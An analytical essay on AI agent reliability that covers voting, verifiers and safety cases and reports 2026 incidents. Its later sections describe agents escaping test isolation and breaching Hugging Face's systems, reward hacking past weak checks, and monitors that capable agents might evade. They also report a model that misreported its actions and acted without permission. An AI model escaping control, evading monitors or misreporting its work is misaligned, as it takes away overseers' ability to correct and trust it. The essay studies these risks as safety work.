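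Voting on an agent's final answers adds little accuracy. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required looking up several facts, and ran each question ten times. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points over a single run. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps, such as a bad search, which tend to lead the agent to the same wrong answer each time.

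Small models on short problems may have more to gain. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) cites a test in which four Qwen3-8B agents with a voting and selection step averaged 71.3% across several benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for one agent. More elaborate teams don't always improve on plain voting. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined 14 workflows designed by an automatic search. Seven of them just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven scored below ordinary self-consistency voting.

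Extra computation also seems to help less as agents improve. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, the number of tokens needed for one more percentage point of success rose about tenfold near the highest scores.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

Unlike a vote, which compares answers with each other, a check compares an answer with the requirement. Some checks take very little work. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check, and using row sums to catch errors in a matrix multiplication takes a tiny fraction of the work of the calculation. Checking whether a literature review missed an important study is much harder, because the reader has to search the literature again.

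A simple check can be useful even if it covers only part of the requirement. In the Towers of Hanoi, checking that a move is legal doesn't establish that it's the right move, but the wrong replies at step 10,241 were illegal, so a few lines of code could have rejected them without a vote. In Checkers Jumping, a program that counted the checkers could have caught most of the errors that made voting fail. Pushkin and Abbé didn't use such tools because they were studying what models can do alone. A developer who wants reliability should use them, since a counting program doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

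With a good automatic check, a developer can sample repeatedly until an answer passes. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and the test is perfect, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt costs g, each check costs v, and an attempt succeeds with probability p, an accepted answer costs (g + v)/p on average. At p = 0.3, that is the cost of about 3.3 attempts and their checks. Unlike voting, repeated sampling can work even when the right answer isn't the most common one, because only one attempt has to be right.

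Real tests also pass some wrong answers. If a checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, then

P(an accepted answer is right) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that one attempt is right | No false approvals | 1% of wrong answers pass | 5% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% |

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that an answer will pass the check, but they don't make an answer that passes more likely to be right. False approvals reduce reliability most on hard tasks, where the checker receives many wrong answers for each right one. To raise a 90% success rate to 99.99%, the checker must approve no more than about one in every 1,100 wrong answers.

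Tests are especially likely to miss faults that rarely cause failures. When coding agents repeated the 1986 N-version experiment, nearly half of the programs that passed the acceptance tests later turned out to be faulty. Most of these failed so rarely that a few hundred random tests would usually miss the fault.

### Models as checkers

When no automatic test exists, a model can act as the checker, or verifier. Developers can train one on answers that people or tests have marked, or prompt an ordinary model to judge. Lee and colleagues prompted the model that had proposed the web actions to choose among five of them. On Online-Mind2Web, one such judgement per step raised success to 27.4%, from 22.6% for an agent with no votes or checks, but used nearly six times the tokens. Voting among ten judgements raised success to 30.7% and used about 12 times the tokens. Twenty judgements did slightly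 worse than ten on both benchmarks.

The judge sometimes rejected a correct action even when nearly all the proposals matched it. Lee and colleagues therefore used the judge only when the votes were divided. This beat majority voting and used fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step. *Bel* (2026) describes another way to choose among proposals, for agents that operate a screen. Choosing among eight proposals per step this way raised the share of correct steps to about 65%, about 4 to 5 percentage points higher than using the model's own first choice.

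Model judges have biases unrelated to the quality of an answer. In one system that *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* examined, a GPT-5 verifier mostly chose from the first four candidates. Judges also disagree. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which used model judges to train a research agent, found that a single judge's verdict differed from the majority of five in 8.2% of cases. Training with five judges instead of one raised the agent's average score from 25.2% to 27.2%. But models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among a panel of them is weaker evidence than agreement among judges who err independently.

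An agent can also review its own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. In one run from another collection, an agent sent a question meant for a colleague to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

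These figures are weak evidence of how often self-review works, because the sample excludes every run in which the agents corrected themselves and succeeded. They also rely on a language model's classifications. But the failures suggest why trying again may not help. By Wang and colleagues' count, restoring the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Wang and colleagues think independent judges who read the ignored evidence could have caught most of the errors, but they didn't test this.

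Some developers already separate the two roles. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a system that reanalyses published economic and social research, in which no agent checks its own work. The system must reproduce the numbers in the original paper's main result before it does anything else. This check takes little work because the right answer is already published, but the new analyses that follow have no published answer to match.

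### Leaving doubtful cases to a person

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed. For three of the four models, this raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was only about 1 point. Three runs cost 3 to 15 cents per question. Agreement between runs predicted failure better than the model's stated confidence, which was hardly better than guessing.

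GPT-5 got about 204 of every 1,000 questions wrong in single runs. With the agreement rule, it gave about 66 wrong answers and passed 448 questions to a person. If the person always answers correctly, the rule prevents 138 errors, so it saves money when an error costs more than about 3.2 times what the person charges per question, ignoring the cost of the extra runs. If the questions for the person were chosen at random, an error would have to cost more than about 4.9 times that charge. Even with the rule, most of the questions passed to the person are ones that GPT-5 would have got right.

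If an agent asks for help on one step in 1,000, it will interrupt someone 1,000 times during a million-step task. In MAKER's run, a rule that called a person after 15 rounds of voting would probably have stopped the task only once, at step 10,241. But disagreement can reveal only errors that vary from run to run. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it took nearly the same steps every time.

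## Whether high-reliability engineering can be applied to general AI

Voting and automatic checks work on a puzzle like the Towers of Hanoi because people can define a correct answer in advance. Several companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do almost any intellectual work a capable person can do, including work nobody has thought of yet. Researchers disagree about whether the methods used to make aircraft and spacecraft reliable would help with such a system.

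### Achiam's proposal and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. He shared their worry. In 2022 he added that the most important thing the field could do was write a specification, however painful. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, "specific behaviors and acceptable error tolerances".

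Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. By his account, such engineers know exactly what a device must do and under what conditions. They have a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts, including what happens when parts fail. They compare test measurements with the model because a mismatch can reveal something they overlooked. The probe's sensor package worked on its first real use, although nobody could test it in the sun's outer atmosphere beforehand.

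Byrnes then imagines an AGI that has to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. By contrast, a sensor at Byrnes's old firm had to report one quantity at fixed intervals, within set limits on noise and drift. The AI entrepreneur would be valuable because it could do a job that nobody could specify so precisely. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check.

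Byrnes doesn't conclude that engineers can do without the practices, because once AGIs are inventing technologies and have a chance to entrench their own power, a bad decision may be impossible to reverse. The AGIs therefore have to work the first time. He thinks a useful specification would describe an AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write or test one. Irreversible harm is also a concern in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where one of the five criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

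Achiam and Byrnes therefore both want rigorous engineering, but disagree about whether a long list of behaviours is a good start. Current practice is closer to Achiam's view. A commenter on Byrnes's post wrote that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is writing a giant specification, which covers requests about medical advice, bioweapons and much else, and grows as the models improve. Another commenter found current models relatively easy to align this way. Byrnes expects AGI to be a different kind of system that keeps learning as it works, so success with today's chatbots doesn't reassure him much.

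Byrnes also considers the objection that the AI entrepreneur needs only a list of prohibitions, such as the law. He answers that an AI that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, while an AI that obeys its spirit would do as well with a single rule against doing bad things as with 300 pages. The second half of this answer overlooks that detailed rules settle cases in which reasonable people disagree about what is bad, and that they give testers something to measure. But Byrnes is right that making the list longer does not make an AI follow it.

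### Unfamiliar conditions

Byrnes doubts ordinary testing mainly because of distribution shift. He compares a language model to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry, indoor track but 10% reliable, or worse, at high speed in cold rain. If 1% of the car's trips are in cold rain and it completes a tenth of those, it fails on about 91 trips in 10,000 instead of one. More testing on the indoor track would not have revealed the problem.

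An engineer who understands tyres and wet roads can predict how a car will handle in the rain without driving it in the rain. Byrnes thinks that developers lack this kind of understanding of AI, and that no safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of AGIs are working, learning and talking to each other.

One objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can correct problems as they appear. Byrnes answers with an analogy to nuclear weapons. Someone who fears that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere gains little safety by testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths, and so on. The analogy fits dangers that give no warning better than it fits problems that can show up early in a mild form, such as dishonesty about completed work. Gradual improvement gives developers a chance to find such problems, provided they look for them and are willing to stop.

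### Adversaries choose the input

An adversary creates a different difficulty. Let f(x) be the probability that a system fails on input x, and P(x) the share of ordinary uses in which x comes up. Then

failure rate in ordinary use = Σ P(x) f(x)

failure rate against an attacker who knows the worst input = max f(x)

Suppose a chatbot always fails on one input in a billion and never on any other. If all inputs are equally common, a billion ordinary uses produce about one failure. An attacker who finds the bad input can make the chatbot fail every time, and can tell other people how. The average failure rate is almost useless for estimating this risk, which depends on how hard the input is to find. Byrnes points out that nobody has yet made a language model that users can't trick into ignoring its rules, despite years of work.

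Developers can make attacks harder. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. This large improvement doesn't make the newer model 99.8% reliable against attack, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 350 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures and may think of methods that the automated ones did not try.

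The AI itself can also be the adversary. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and the model may learn to get the reward without doing what its developers intended. If the model has to get past a weak check to earn the reward, training can push it towards any method that works. A check that has never failed with ordinary programs may therefore fail quickly when a capable agent is looking for gaps.

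### Specifying forbidden states

One commenter replied to Byrnes that engineers can specify the outcomes they want to avoid, and the states in which those outcomes become possible, without specifying everything a system does. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, engineers should treat "outdoors during a thunderstorm" as a state the design must prevent.

The commenter was drawing on Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic methods. In one of these, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts list the losses they cannot accept and the states that would lead to those losses in the worst conditions. They turn each dangerous state into a constraint by stating its opposite. They then map who controls what, and work out how each control action could fail to maintain the constraints, even if no component breaks.

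*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an imaginary AI company modelled on public documents from real ones. The company's engineers use an AI agent to write code, and a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent. In one dangerous state, the safeguards no longer match what the model can do, so one constraint requires them to match at all times. Another requires the company to detect any mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

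The safety team can stop the agent, but the analysis identified ways the command could come too late. Even when every part works as designed, the warning might sit in a queue, or the team might see it at once but lose time getting a decision.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set a target in August 2026 of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in the hour these two steps allow. By November, OpenAI had a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control shortens the delay after somebody decides to stop the model, but not the time it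 takes to notice a problem and decide.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a companion method that looks for problems caused by ordinary variation in how people work. In their analysis, one set of company policies controls the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the thresholds for alerts. If managers want faster work and staff grow tired of false alarms, all three safeguards may loosen together over several months, which would be a common-cause failure. Replacing the AI model could create a gap overnight, because the company had adjusted its monitoring to the old one.

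A list of forbidden states holds up better under distribution shift than a list of desired behaviours. A rule that no agent may change important code without approval still makes sense when nobody foresaw the agent's task. But analysts can forbid only the states they think of, and the AGI Byrnes describes would invent technologies that create new states.

Analysts using STPA assume the worst conditions, which helps against an adversary because they don't need to estimate how often an attack will happen. But a person or system still has to enforce each constraint, and an adversary can attack that person or system. Carlucci and colleagues warn that their companion method assumes everyone is doing their best, which would be false of an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring. They also had no data from inside a company, so they couldn't say whether the hazards they listed occur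 in practice, or how often.

Another commenter suggests applying reliability engineering to the physical resources an AI needs. Engineers may not be able to predict an AGI's business plan, but they understand electricity and could build a very reliable switch to cut power to its data centre. The switch would work regardless of what the AI was doing, but it would not help if nobody knew when to use it or if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

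### Reliable parts and many copies

Some commenters wanted to start with narrower goals, such as making a single call to a language model succeed 99.99% of the time at a specific task. They thought this would help, just as better brakes make cars safer without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes replied that this is better than nothing, but that a part tested in familiar conditions can still fail in unfamiliar ones.

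Narrowness helps most when it also limits what the system can affect. An AI that only writes mathematical proofs could be extremely capable, and a small program could check each proof even if its subject was new. Distribution shift would then be much less of a problem, although people would still have to check that each theorem matches what they meant. An adversary would have to find a fault in the checker or escape from the computer. Byrnes answers that an AI that can run whole companies alone would be worth so much money that somebody will try to build one, however useful the narrow systems are.

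Reliable steps also don't guarantee an acceptable result, so a 99.99% success rate per step may be the wrong measure for a long task. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents in which it worked around safeguards. In one incident, each step could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the outcome. The company responded by monitoring the whole sequence of actions as well as the individual steps.

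A commenter with experience of high-reliability computer systems suggested having many AIs check one another. If 99.9% of the copies in a data centre behave as intended, the task is like building a reliable institution out of unreliable people, which societies have some practice in. A majority vote among the copies would correct many unrelated errors, but it would help less when copies fail in the same way, as is true of other backups.

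Copies of one model have the same training, so they may share many failures, and even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A new situation that confuses one copy is likely to confuse the others at the same time. An attacker who finds an input that fools one copy can send it to all of them. The copies might also cooperate against their owners. A committee of AIs is therefore most useful against occasional, unrelated errors, and gives much less protection against the two problems that worry Byrnes most.

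### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet during training, which its isolation should have prevented. California later sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet.

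OpenAI could investigate these incidents and change its systems, so they were not the irreversible disasters that Byrnes fears. But they show how quickly a barrier's reliability can become inadequate. If agents escape in one run out of 10,000, a company that performs 100,000 runs should expect ten escapes. The rate may also rise with each new model, because a more capable agent is better at finding gaps in the same barrier.

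OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face breach that developers should not rely on isolation alone. The company now trains its most advanced models behind several layers of isolation, without live internet access, and monitors them. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

Monitoring adds little to isolation if an agent clever enough to escape can also hide its escape. Testing the barriers with the strongest available models as attackers is more realistic than testing them with ordinary software, but it can't show how well the barriers would hold against the next, more capable model.

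### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Besides listing the completed tests, the developer has to explain why they support that conclusion.

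In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. The guidelines cover how the company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to the model's use inside or outside the company.

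Someone other than the main author of a safety case writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a newly discovered weakness could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

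The veto partly addresses a gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' published safety frameworks, which named someone with authority to expand a model's use but no one with authority to cut it back. The dissent resembles a second nurse's check of a drug, and is more useful if the dissenter estimates the risk before reading the first team's answer.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is close to Byrnes's objection. An aircraft maker can support its safety case with physical models that predict how a wing will behave in untested conditions. An AI developer has to rely much more on tests of its current system, and the results may not apply to the next one.

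The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list, but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count blocked attempts to do something forbidden as incidents. This would give the company more data to learn from. If the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, counting only the successful attempts would leave it with one incident to study instead of 100.

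Outside reviewers may catch problems that a company's own staff miss. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect them doing so.

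### Reliability bought with delay

Developers also paid for caution in 2026 by training and releasing models later than they could have.

| What the developer held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To strengthen isolation and monitoring |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
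| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic's initial training of new advanced models | Six weeks | Anthropic said only that safety incidents did not prompt the decision |

The last row comes from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites the technology site TechCrunch.

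OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, though they did not stop all of its work. Monitoring also uses computing power continuously, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. That is far less than the 100% that running a second full copy would add, but it is still a lot for a company running so many models.

The cancelled release is the best example of the practices Achiam wanted. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about which actions it had taken, pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had decided how the model should behave, measured how far it fell short and held it back. But deciding how the model should behave had not been enough to make it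 behave that way, which supports Byrnes. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose its whole investment.

It is harder to tell how much the pauses improved reliability. OpenAI described its stronger isolation on 18 August, while it was still moving some of its work to the new systems, and the next model reached the internet about a month later. There might have been more escapes without the pause, but OpenAI has not published escape rates from before and after it.

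Delay is a greater disadvantage when developers compete. A commenter on Byrnes's post who had worked on large computing services said that after about three nines (99.9% reliability), each further improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last, partly in lost features and slower changes. He expected less careful rivals to overtake any developer that made those sacrifices. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

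Byrnes doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or even desire to do rigorous reliability engineering. The pauses show some willingness, but people inside the companies have raised similar doubts. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes Robinson's argument that culture matters more than any specific rule. This is the view of one former employee, but he worked closely on the reports that outsiders use to judge how careful OpenAI is.

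In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. One reason it gave was that its September pause had hurt it competitively, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
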